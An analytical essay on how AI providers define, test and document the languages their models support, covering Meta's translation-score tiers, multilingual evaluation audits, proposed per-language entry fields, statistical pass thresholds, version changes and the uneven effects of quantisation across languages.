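Meta's Muse Glimmer team explain exactly how a language gets onto their list. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 26 October 2026, is a model with 30 billion parameters that people can run on their own computers. The team had it translate into and out of English on three test sets, the largest of which covers 274 language varieties. They scored the translations with chrF++, the 100-point measure that Mukherjee and colleagues used too. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a language has:

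- strong support if it scores at least 50 in both directions on at least one test set;
- usable support if it scores between 40 and 49 on the same basis.

The weaker direction therefore determines the result, on whichever test set suits the language best. Eighty-eight varieties have strong support and 49 have usable support, 137 in total.

The rule absurdly leaves Chinese, Japanese and Korean off the list. Muse Glimmer scores above 56 when it translates from them into English, but only 34 to 37 in the other direction. The low scores are partly due to the measure, which works badly for scripts that have no spaces between words or that write a syllable as a single character.

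The team don't believe the result either. They point out that the model does as well in these three languages as in strongly supported ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but they kept to the rule. Elsewhere, *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes Chinese and Japanese as strongly supported. Publishing the exception beside the rule was honest, but the exception is in a paragraph of prose, so software that read only the list and declined requests in all other languages would turn away well over a billion people.

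Strong support also means only that the model translates well. The team tested Muse Glimmer in English and ten other languages on longer tasks that required it to plan, search and act in a simulated digital environment. It completed 73.7% of them in English, 65.9% in German, 53.6% in Hindi and 50.0% in Japanese. The team conclude that translation quality poorly predicts whether a model is ready for such tasks. A company that wanted an assistant to manage Hindi speakers' calendars would learn little from Hindi's place in the strong tier.

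The report is unusually frank about one weakness, stating that Muse Glimmer lacks sufficient coverage of Wolof, which is widely spoken in Senegal. The model averages 80.1 on a knowledge test in 29 languages, or 81.5 without Wolof. This implies a Wolof score of only about 40, which the overall average almost completely hides.

Meta's labels are more precise than Google's. Northern and Central Kurdish have separate entries, each with its script. Hindi has strong support in its usual Devanagari script but only usable support in Latin letters, which many people use when typing on their phones. This precision also inflates the total, because Standard and Québécois French count as two varieties, as do European and Brazilian Portuguese. Meta's total of 137 therefore isn't directly comparable to Google's 109.

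### Lists that describe a product

OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* answers the question "What languages do you support?" with a list of 59. These are the languages available for ChatGPT's menus and buttons. The list omits Hebrew, and also English, presumably because it is the default. It helps someone who wants the settings page in Georgian, but it doesn't show what the underlying model can do.

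OpenAI publishes evidence about its models in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The 2024 card for GPT-4o described tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, of which only Amharic and Swahili are on the menu list today. The card for GPT-5 included results on MMLU, the exam that Global-MMLU extends to more languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, an article in the trade press, reported that the new model was only marginally better than some of OpenAI's existing models, or even slightly worse. A deployer would want to know about such a drop before switching versions, but a list of menu languages would not show it.

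*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) counted how many of the European Union's 24 official languages each company claimed to support. It also reported that it was hard to find out which languages the models supported or what support meant. Companies often described a product such as ChatGPT rather than the underlying model. The count was 22 for ChatGPT, 22 for Google's Gemini, seven for Mistral Large 2, six for Meta's Llama 3 and three for Anthropic's Claude.

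The differences reflect how the companies wrote their documentation more than what the models could do. ChatGPT's 22 came from an earlier version of the menu page. Claude's three came from a sentence in which Anthropic named Portuguese, French and German as Claude's best languages after English. Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that these three referred to translation. Anthropic also said Claude knew more than a dozen languages. Mistral claimed "dozens of languages" and named 11 as examples.

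The same count today would give a different ranking. ChatGPT's menus still cover 22 of the 24 official EU languages, counting English, and leave out Irish and Maltese. Google now lists all 24. Llama 4 has the same six as Llama 3, but Muse Glimmer's strong tier contains all 23 official languages other than English. Anthropic publishes scores for six. In its 2026 self-report, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could name only 18 languages, fewer than the 22 EU languages alone in Google's 2024 claim.

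### Looking up Welsh

A deployer planning a service in Welsh would get a different kind of answer from each of these documents.

| Source | Date | Languages | What a deployer learns about Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Undated, autumn 2026 or later | 109 | Every Gemini model supports it, with no score |
| Anthropic | Undated | 15 with scores | No score, only the general claim about most world languages |
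| Microsoft's copy of the Llama 4 card | Model released April 2025 | 12 | Out of scope |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | October 2026 | 137 varieties | Strong support, judged by translation |
| OpenAI | Undated | 59 for menus | No Welsh menus, and nothing about the model |

Only Muse Glimmer's entry is based on a stated test of the model's Welsh. The list gives the tier but not the score, so readers can't tell a Welsh score of 51 from one of 70.

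None of the five documents includes a history of changes, though a reader could piece one together for Meta from separate releases. Llama 3.2 officially supported eight languages, Llama 4 added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and Muse Glimmer has 137 language varieties. Much of the last increase probably comes from a new definition. Meta used to list the languages it officially supported but now lists every language that passed a translation test, so the totals don't show how much the models improved.

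The documents also lack a rule for what the model should do when a request is in an unlisted language. Meta comes closest by putting other languages out of scope in its Llama 4 card, but that condition applies to developers and doesn't stop the model from answering. In the same card, Meta reports that it worked hard to make Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests. That work addressed excessive caution about safety, but it may also make the model less inclined to decline a harmless request in an unlisted language such as Welsh.

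### How often providers report their evidence

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined how much evidence providers publish about their models' languages. The team, based mainly at Microsoft Research India, read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download them, and eight were closed. A release earned one point for each "yes" to five questions:

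- Does the provider disclose which languages the training data contained?
- Does it report results on any multilingual test?
- Does it list the languages it tested?
- Does it name a method for detecting contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data?
- Does it report what that check found?

The releases averaged 1.87 points out of five, with open-weight models averaging 2.47 and closed models 0.75. Providers reported no multilingual test for 35% of the releases. They published a breakdown of training languages for 60% of the open releases and none of the eight closed ones. Only one closed release had a list of the languages tested.

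The overall average slightly understates how open providers are about languages. Two of the five points are for contamination checks, and a provider can be open about its languages and still lose both. Only three providers reported results from such a check. On the other three questions, the published percentages come to about 1.6 points out of three. Contamination is still a serious problem for small languages, because a score based on a single leaked test means very little.

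The audit also does not cover whether a provider publishes a list of supported languages. A company could list 109 languages, test none of them and score zero, while another could score three without stating which languages it supports. The result is therefore best read as a measure of the evidence providers would need to justify such a list.

Cohere's Aya models did best on openness, with results in 23 to 70 languages depending on the model. But Uppadhyay and colleagues found little multilingual evidence for Cohere's Command R+, Mistral 3, xAI's Grok or OpenAI's GPT. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, described it as "very English centric". Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its model on 22 Indian languages but seems to have evaluated it mainly on a new test it made itself, with another language model scoring the answers.

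Even providers that report results rarely use the same tests. The three most popular multilingual tests each appeared in only four of the 23 releases, so a buyer can seldom compare two models in the same language. Providers are only partly to blame, because many languages have few tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues surveyed 51 collections of tests and found that the best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 kinds of task. Low-resource languages usually had tests for one to three, often just translation and sorting texts by topic or sentiment.

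Safety is the largest gap. Mukherjee and colleagues want safety results for every supported language, but Uppadhyay and colleagues found multilingual safety tests for only four of 23 releases: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the other 19, providers either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

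## What a language entry would need to record

Mukherjee and colleagues specify only that their evaluation cards should contain quality and safety results. Uppadhyay and colleagues also call for a standard card, which would name the datasets behind each language's results and account for leaked test questions. Neither paper gives a full list of fields. Each field below prevents a mistake that a deployer could easily make.

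### Language, variety and script

A code and a script identify most languages well enough, but some, such as Aragonese, a small language of north-eastern Spain, have more than one written standard. In *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties*, De la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues (2026) adapted MADLAD-400, an open translation model from Google, to Asturian, Aragonese and Aranese. From Spanish into Aragonese, their model scored 44.0 BLEU on FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200, while an older system, TAN-IBE, scored 60.4. On 224 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, their model scored higher, with 50.9 against 45.0 for TAN-IBE.

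The two tests use different written varieties of Aragonese. FLORES+ mostly uses "lo" and "la" for "the", while Aragonese Wikipedia, which supplied the new model's training text, mostly uses "o" and "a". Both are proper written Aragonese. The Wikipedia test may favour the new model for other reasons too, so neither result shows which system is better. An entry should therefore name both the written standard the test follows and the one the model writes.

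Broad language names are also a problem because they don't specify the variety. The original MADLAD-400 can translate into Occitan, but only writes the Languedocien variety. Aranese, the variety with official status in Catalonia, differs enough that a Catalan public office could not rely on an entry for "Occitan".

### Direction, task and modality

A language entry needs separate results for reading and writing. To sort letters from residents, a town council needs a model that understands Asturian, but the model's Asturian has to be much better if it also writes the replies. Mukherjee and colleagues expect this gap between reading and writing in Mirandese and Asturian.

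The task needs its own field too, because support can differ from one task to the next.

Modality means the form the language takes as input or output, such as typed text, speech or a photographed document. Peppin and colleagues note that the gap between languages is wider for models that handle sound and images, because these models often need training data that combines sound or images with the language. A good score on typed Asturian is no evidence that a voice assistant will understand an Asturian speaker on the phone.

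### Why one score misleads

Multiple-choice scores like Anthropic's don't show how well a model writes. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared multiple-choice with written answers on a test of truthfulness. Models trained to follow instructions had roughly equal average multiple-choice scores in every language except Basque. The languages compared rather differently when another language model judged the written answers, and those judgments agreed better with human ratings than the multiple-choice scores did.

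Text in the right language can still be a bad translation. A widely used language identifier labels Asturian as Spanish, so de la Torre Veguillas's team looked for typically Asturian words such as "ye" and "tamién". Of their model's translations from English, 61% contained enough of these words to count as Asturian, compared with 58% of the human translations. But the team noticed mistakes in meaning in the model's translations, including verbs in the wrong grammatical person.

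Translation scores are hard to interpret too. The same model scored 29.9 BLEU translating English into Asturian but only 17.8 from Spanish, which is far closer to Asturian. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues attribute the gap to the FLORES+ Asturian sentences, which are free translations, but the translations from English were scored against the same sentences, so that can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the Spanish sentences are the ones that stray from the original. An entry that gave only the score from Spanish would make the model look worst at what should be its easiest translation task.

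Documented support also did not ensure consistent moral reasoning. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One test had 194 dilemmas per language, with judgments collected from speakers of that language. The models' F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The gaps also appeared in the Qwen and Gemma models, whose documentation covers all six languages.

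The Hindi score is suspiciously low. A program that always picked the first of two actions, when each was correct half the time, would score about 0.33 on the version of F1 that Farid's team used. The models may have kept picking the same option in Hindi, or given answers that the software couldn't read, as happened in one of the published examples. A deployer would need a different remedy for each problem, so an entry should describe the errors as well as count them.

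### Sample size and uncertainty

Each result needs the name of the test, the number of items and a margin of error. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin is roughly:

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 1,000. A model that scores 80% in one language and 75% in another may therefore be equally good in both if each test had only 100 questions. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, not for a test written entirely in the wrong variety of a language, as in the Aragonese case.

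### Safety in the language itself

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Peppin and colleagues reproduce results from 2024 in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in lower-resource languages. It also gave more irrelevant answers in those languages. A model that doesn't understand a request for a dangerous recipe is unlikely to provide a useful one, so a low rate of harmful answers could mean either that the model refuses dangerous requests or that it doesn't understand them.

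A language entry should report safety results next to quality results. It should give the share of harmful requests the model answered and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused, each with the English figure for comparison.

Providers would have trouble filling in this field at present. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 collections of multilingual tests, counting each dataset in each language as one row, and found only about 25 safety rows. The true number may be somewhat higher, because their percentages imply about 25 safety rows for class 5 languages alone (7% of 360). Class 0 languages, which have the least data, have perhaps two safety rows between them (1% of 178).

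### Who wrote the test, and in which language

The audit covered 242 datasets and 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Many of the others appear in just one, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second test. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share of languages with a single dataset at 36%, but they also give a count of 48, which would be 22%. The audit found tests for two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

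Of all the test rows, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted. The share written in the language itself falls to about 20% in class 0.

Translation can make a test unnatural in ways that a score doesn't reveal. The phrasing may be stiff, and the questions may concern things that matter mainly to English speakers. For example, a model could do well on a question about American court procedure translated into Yoruba and know nothing about Nigerian courts.

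Translated tests ask the same questions in every language, which makes the results easier to compare. Tests written by speakers of a language are better evidence of how a model will serve them, but usually cover few languages. The audit found this trade-off throughout. A provider could reasonably use both kinds, as long as the entry states which kind of test produced each result.

### When the model has already seen the test

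Contamination can happen unintentionally. A researcher puts a test on the web, a crawler collects it, and a later model is trained on it. The model may then reproduce answers that it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate its ability.

A buyer who distrusts one English test can look at dozens of others, but if a language has only one test dataset, contamination can invalidate the only evidence that the model works in that language. The leaked test doesn't have to be in the same language. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had learned an English test also got inflated scores on its translations.

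To look for contamination, Uppadhyay's team used a method called STAMP. They had a model write nine paraphrases of each test item, then compared the tested model's performance on the original and the paraphrases. A model that does clearly better on the original wording has probably seen it before. They ran this on seven models and nine datasets, and counted how many combinations of model and language showed signs of contamination:

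| Dataset | What it tests | Combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 67.9% |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM | School mathematics in African languages | 21.0% |
| Global-MMLU | Exam questions | 1.7% |
| FLORES | Translation | 1.2% |
| MILU | Knowledge, in Indian languages | 0.0% |

Newer tests mostly had lower figures, but a low figure doesn't prove that a test is clean. Earlier studies using other methods found signs of contamination from FLORES in all seven models they examined. The statistical cut-off that Uppadhyay's team used should also falsely flag about 5% of clean cases, so rates of 0 to 2% suggest that the method is cautious and may miss real leaks.

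Detection of memorised tests is weakest in small languages, where it matters most. These methods need a language model to write the altered versions, and the model may do this badly in a small language. In another method, the tested model had to pick the original item out from near-copies written by GPT-4.1. The Amharic copies of AfriMGSM differed from the originals by only 5.8% on average, so a model that had memorised the test could still have failed to pick out the originals.

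Some test makers try to keep their tests out of training data. *PILAR*, a collection of texts in the small Romance languages of Spain, includes revised Asturian sentences from FLORES+ in a password-protected file. The password is printed beside the file, so it stops only automatic crawlers. Unpublished questions are safer, but outsiders can't check them. An entry should record when the test became public, how the provider looked for contamination and what it found.

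### Known failures, token cost and reviewers

A short description of typical failures can be more useful than another score. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues report that their model sometimes answers in Spanish when asked to translate a short, informal sentence into Asturian. A company building a chat app would quickly run into this problem, but someone translating encyclopaedia articles may never notice it.

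Token cost is the easiest field to fill in. Providers usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once. If a text needs twice as many tokens in one language as in English, processing it costs twice as much and only half as much text fits. Peppin and colleagues use data from 2023 to show that ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in most non-Latin scripts. Those figures are too old to use for current models, but a provider could run FLORES+ through its own tokenizer and get new ones within minutes, without hiring speakers of each language.

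Finding out who checked the results is harder. Only eight of the 51 collections in the audit report the background of the people who labelled the data, and 17 disclose what they were paid. Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, although these judges often disagree with people, particularly in low-resource languages. An entry should state how many people read the output, whether they were native speakers of the variety tested, how often they agreed, and whether they worked for the provider.

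### A worked entry for Asturian

The table below shows a possible entry for an imaginary model that is strong in Spanish and Portuguese. All performance figures are illustrative, but the writing failures are real and come from de la Torre Veguillas's model.

| Field | Following instructions | Writing letters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Example Model 3.1 | Example Model 3.1 |
| Language | Asturian (ast), Latin script, standard of the Academia de la Llingua Asturiana | Same |
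| Direction | Asturian in, Spanish out | Spanish in, Asturian out |
| Modality | Typed text; speech not tested | Typed text; speech not tested |
| Test | 100 instructions written by Asturian speakers | 100 letters requested by Asturian speakers |
| Quality | 91 carried out correctly (margin: 85–97%) | 96 recognisable as Asturian, 41 good enough to send (margin: 31–51%) |
| Safety | Answered 12 of 200 harmful requests, compared with 4 in English; requests translated from English | Not tested |
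| Contamination | Questions new and unpublished | Questions new and unpublished |
| Known failures | Misreads words that look Spanish but have another meaning | Slips into Spanish in short, informal messages; uses the wrong grammatical person |
| Token cost | 1.3 times English for the same text | 1.3 times English for the same text |
| Checked by | Two paid native speakers, independent of the provider, who agreed on 94 answers | Three paid native speakers, independent of the provider, who all agreed on 78 letters |

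Based on this entry, the town council could let the model sort residents' letters, with some care about safety, but would need a person to write the replies. Labelling Asturian only as "supported" or "not supported" would have encouraged the council to automate both jobs or neither.

More than half of the 96 letters that pass as Asturian are too poor to send, and language identification alone would miss this. Translation scores might miss it too. On chrF, the version of chrF++ that compares only characters, the real model scored 51.5 from Spanish into Asturian and 50.1 in the other direction. Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the model reads and writes Asturian about equally well.

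The entry does not record whether a score of 91 or 41 out of 100 is good enough, because that depends on the provider's pass mark, which is a separate decision.

### Who would pay for 200 entries?

One objection is that doing this for every language would cost too much. Suppose a provider tests 200 languages on five tasks, with 100 answers per task, and two readers each spend five minutes on every answer. That comes to 100,000 answers and nearly 17,000 hours of reading. At an assumed $30 an hour, the reading would cost about $500,000 for each model version, excluding the cost of writing the questions.

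The largest providers could pay that, but a university group that releases an open model could not, and even a rich company can't always find the readers. Peppin and colleagues describe how 35 volunteers began contributing Burmese data to Cohere's Aya project, then withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar. The objection therefore holds for full entries for every language, but there are cheaper ways to publish something useful.

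One is to accept different amounts of evidence and label them clearly:

| Label | Evidence | What a deployer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by speakers | Native speakers judged the output on a stated task | How well the model does that task |
| Public test | Software scored the output on a shared test | Roughly how the model compares with others |
| Recognised only | Language identification gave the right label | The output looks like the language |
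| Not tested | None | Nothing |

The provider could spend most of its money on the languages its users write in most often, but low use of a language may mean that people gave up on the model because it writes that language badly.

Shared test sets spread the work further. In *Expanding the FLORES+ Multilingual Benchmark*, Pérez-Ortiz, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2024) thoroughly revised the Asturian sentences and added sets for Aragonese and Aranese. Their work supported a translation competition, so the competing teams didn't have to build their own tests. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* (Sánchez-Martínez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) reports 87 submissions from 17 teams. However, everyone who uses a shared test is also affected by its faults, such as the choice of Aragonese variety, and a popular test is more likely to leak into training data.

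Speakers' own organisations could do some of the checking. In the audit, datasets built by local communities were the most likely to reflect local life, and Uppadhyay and colleagues want communities to help choose the tasks and decide what counts as a failure. Such checking would work better for Asturian, which has a language academy, than for a language with no institutions. Wealthy companies shouldn't get this work for free, which is a good reason for entries to disclose pay.

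Any field without a test result should be marked "not tested". If it is left blank, one reader may take it as a pass and another as a fail. The label also separates languages in which a model did badly from those that nobody has tried. A provider could still advertise 100 languages with nearly every field marked "not tested", but buyers would see how little evidence it had, and speakers of those languages would know which tests to run first.

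## Setting the threshold and keeping versions

The imaginary model in the Asturian entry followed 91 of 100 instructions correctly and wrote 41 of 100 letters well enough to send. The provider needs a threshold to turn those results into a support list. With a threshold of 80%, Asturian would count as supported for following instructions but not for writing letters. Mukherjee and colleagues don't propose a threshold. Translation and speech services also have to choose one whenever they launch a language, and their rules vary a lot.

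### How services decided to launch a language

According to Google's *From Amharic to Xhosa, introducing Translate in 13 new languages* (2016), a language needed a written form and a significant amount of translated text on the web before Google would add it to Translate. These requirements make good translations more likely, but they don't measure translation quality.

*Speech to text*, OpenAI's guide for developers, listed only the languages in which its speech recognition model had a word error rate below 50%. The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The guide listed 57 languages, although OpenAI had trained the underlying model on 98. The threshold is very lenient, since a language would pass with an average of nine mistakes per 20 words. The guide warned that the model would still return low-quality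 results in the other languages, so the threshold didn't limit which languages the model attempted.

In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Google researchers assessed languages with hardly any translated text by translating English sentences into each language and back, then comparing the result with the original using chrF. They excluded sentences if language identification showed that the translation out of English was in the wrong language. Of the 630 languages with a valid score, 268 scored above 30, which the researchers tentatively called "hopeful quality". They also used a threshold of 50, the lowest score of any language for which the model had learned from real translations, and 147 languages reached it.

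The researchers warned that a high score might not mean good translations, so they also had people rate translations from 0 to 6. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, scored about 60 on ordinary chrF, but raters judged 20% of the translations to be nonsense or in the wrong language, and native speakers confirmed that the translations were unusable. The model often wrote some other kind of English, which shares many character sequences with Nigerian Pidgin.

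Human ratings are hard to compare across languages because some raters are stricter than others. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's solution. Raters scored translations in their own language from 1 to 5 for meaning, and also scored a shared set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. If the Zulu raters gave the shared set an average of 3.2 when its agreed score was 3.0, the team would subtract 0.2 from their Zulu scores. A launch threshold would then mean roughly the same thing in each language. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing English with Zulu.

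Outside researchers have set thresholds too. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested translation of mostly medical text in 36 languages. They counted a system as usable if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and as borderline if it passed only one. A small check with human raters suggested that these thresholds were about right for translation into English. Google's standard for launching a language is evidently lower, since Google Translate supports Dinka, a language of South Sudan, although none of the systems they tested reached even the borderline level from Dinka into English.

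### A fixed floor, a floor relative to English, or tiers

A fixed floor is the same minimum score for every language. It works well if the score is the share of tasks that speakers judged successful, because 80% then means much the same in Welsh as in Hindi. It works badly with automatic translation scores.

BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland, can express "I can't sing so well so I don't want to be a singer" in two words, so a small mistake in the ending of each would leave no matches. When Google's 2022 model translated from English, it scored lower on BLEU for Oromo (3.8) than for Krio (10.6), but higher on the character-based metric chrF (40.1 for Oromo and 36.2 for Krio). The model scored poorly on both metrics in Tigrinya, yet human raters rated its translations highly. Google Cloud's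 *Evaluate translation models* advises customers to use BLEU mainly for comparisons within one language or body of text. A single BLEU floor is therefore safer for translation into English, where every score compares English with English, than for translation out of it.

A relative floor requires a minimum percentage of the model's own English score, the measure Anthropic uses to report its results. This allows for the difficulty of the test, because a hard test lowers the English score too. But it measures equality between languages more than usefulness. A model that gets 50% in English and 45% in Welsh would pass a relative floor of 85%, even though it gets most Welsh questions wrong. A language can also fail because English improved. If a new version raises English from 80% to 90% and leaves Welsh at 72%, the Welsh ratio drops from 90% to 80%, and Welsh would fall below the 85% floor even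 though the model is no worse at it. A provider could avoid both problems by using a fixed floor to decide on support and publishing the ratio beside it.

Tiers, such as "strong" and "usable" support in Meta's list for Muse Glimmer, give readers more information than a yes or no. They also create more boundaries, and a language near any of them can change tier by chance. A provider can abuse the lowest tier by counting its languages in a headline total while labeling them experimental in the small print.

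Whichever rule the provider chooses, it has to decide how to count missing answers. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety software blocked or that the model didn't answer, which make up at most 1.7% of the questions for each score. Bansal and colleagues kept failed translations in the score and treated blocked ones as blank. Their approach is better for a support list, because a blank reply is no use to the person who asked.

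### Allowing for luck

A model can pass a test because it happened to get easy questions. To guard against this, the provider can require the lower end of the score's margin of error, not just the score, to reach the floor.

The usual formula for that margin is unreliable for high scores on short tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 would have a margin of zero, as if it could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that avoids this problem. Its lower bound is:

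L = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 correct answers out of 50, p is 0.9 and the formula gives:

L = (0.9 + 0.038 − 0.092) / 1.077 ≈ 0.79

With a floor of 80%, the language narrowly fails. It would have passed under the usual margin, which gives a lower bound of 82%. A model that gets 180 out of 200 also scores 90%, but its lower bound is about 85%, so it passes.

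The table shows how much the length of the test matters with a floor of 80%.

| Questions | Correct answers needed to pass | Chance of passing if the model's true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 43% |
| 100 | 88 | 80% |
| 200 | 172 | 97% |

This rule doesn't remove luck entirely. If a model's true rate in a language is exactly 80%, it still has about a 2.5% chance of passing, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. If 200 languages were all exactly at this floor, about five would pass by chance. In practice there would be fewer, since most languages would be well above or below the floor. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If a provider ran three independent tests and kept the best result, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.975³, or about 7%, which is about 15 of the 200 languages. Meta's rule for Muse Glimmer has this weakness, because it counts whichever test set suits the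 language best.

The rule puts small languages at a disadvantage because they tend to have short tests. On a 50-question test, a language in which the model is right 90% of the time would fail more often than it passed. The fairest solution is to allow a third result. A language is supported if the whole interval is above the floor, unsupported if the whole interval is below it, and undecided otherwise. A score of 45 out of 50 gives an interval from 79% to 96%, so the provider should ask more questions before telling speakers that the model doesn't support their language.

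### One name, several models

Anthropic's Yoruba scores showed that a small model may need a shorter list of supported languages than a large one from the same family, but larger models aren't always better. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini could translate from English into Kurmanji Kurdish, while the full GPT-5.4 always wrote Sorani Kurdish instead. The mini model also scored higher on chrF++ when translating into Hindi (62.8 against 60.3) and Nepali (52.4 against 49.2).

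Quality can change under a single name too. Bansal's team put the same sentences through Google's and Microsoft's translation services in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and scored all the results with the same software. These are some of the chrF++ scores:

| Service and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Somali to English | 57.5 | 37.1 | 59.4 |
| Google, Arabic to English | 69.6 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
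| Microsoft, English to Pashto | 46.6 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Microsoft, English to Lingala | 59.0 | 58.2 | 65.6 |

If the minimum chrF++ score were 45, Somali would have been on Google's list in 2023, off it in 2025 and back on it in 2026. A charity that tested the service in 2023 and relied on it in 2025 would have received far worse translations without changing anything itself. Arabic scores barely changed over the same period, so testing only a few major languages would have missed the problem. Three snapshots aren't enough to determine when the drop began or how long it lasted, and Bansal's team don't identify a cause.

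These are translation services, but a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot in the same way, and some model names seem designed to allow this. ReqLLM's *Model Support Evidence* (2026), a file that comes with a software library for calling language models, includes "gemini-pro-latest" and "chat-latest" alongside fixed names such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". A list of supported languages for a "latest" name could be wrong as soon as the provider points the name at another model.

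### Compression can harm some languages more than others

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory the weights need to about a quarter, which helps the model run on a laptop or phone. The compressed model usually keeps the original's name, perhaps with a short suffix.

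In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) compressed four small models to four bits and tested them in eight languages on ten-option exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after compression for the two larger models.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5 → 61.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 49.2 → 42.0 |
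| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0 → 66.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 | 3.6 → 1.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 29.9 → 23.0 |

After compression, Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic but only about four in English and Hindi. Qwen lost nothing in English but seven points in Swahili, so someone who tested it only in English would have concluded that compression was harmless. A minimum score set relative to English could also mislead, because Gemma's Hindi score stayed at about 86% of its English score while both fell.

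Qwen's Hindi result needs more caution. Random guessing would get 10%, so a score of 3.6% means the model mostly failed to give an answer the software could count. The test format may have caused the low score, because the score was just as bad before compression and the same model got 55% in Arabic. Soualhi instead treats such scores as a collapse of the model's ability in the language. Soualhi also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have recovered some of the losses.

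Harsher compression can do more damage. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) compressed Qwen2.5-3B to three bits, using English text to guide the process, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original level in English, 3.04 times in Japanese, 3.49 times in Korean and 4.37 times in Arabic. The increases in French and Spanish were only slightly larger than in English. A correction trained for each language recovered 70–83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, so a provider that finds such damage may be able to repair some of it.

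However, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which is many times larger than the other models and was compressed by a different method. The researchers found no significant benefit from guiding the compression with text in other languages. They didn't have native speakers judge how natural the writing was, though, and they note that earlier work had found a loss there.

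Compression can also affect safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that compression changed models' results on harmful instructions more in other languages than in English, but on one test of stereotypes it changed English results more than French ones. Because the pattern differed between tests, a provider can't predict the effect on a particular language without testing the compressed model.

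Anyone can compress an open-weight model, so the provider can't test every copy. The provider's list of supported languages should therefore name the exact file and precision it tested, and a deployer who compresses the model further should treat the result as a new version.

### Before and after for one language

Suppose the provider of Example Model 3.1 releases version 3.2 and tests it on the same 100 Asturian instructions. The new version gets 83 right, down from 91. If the provider compares only the totals, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the eight-point drop could be due to chance.

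The provider can learn more by comparing the answers one by one:

| | 3.2 correct | 3.2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **3.1 correct** | 81 | 10 |
| **3.1 wrong** | 2 | 7 |

Only 12 answers changed, and ten of them got worse. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be an improvement as a decline. Twelve coin tosses split 10–2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse at Asturian. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

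On its own, Asturian's score of 83 out of 100 has a Wilson interval of 74% to 89%, so it doesn't establish whether the language meets a floor of 80%. Removing Asturian at once would be hasty, because with 200 languages and a 5% cut-off, up to ten could set off a false alarm even if nothing had changed. The provider could mark Asturian as "under review", test it with new instructions, and remove it if the new results confirm the drop. This would also stop languages near the floor from going on and off the list with every release.

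### What the version record should contain

A version record explains how one list differs from the last. For the imaginary model, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Example Model 3.2, 16-bit weights, replacing 3.1 |
| Dates | Tested 1–12 February; list published 1 March |
| Added | Aragonese, following instructions: 181 of 200 correct |
| Removed | None |
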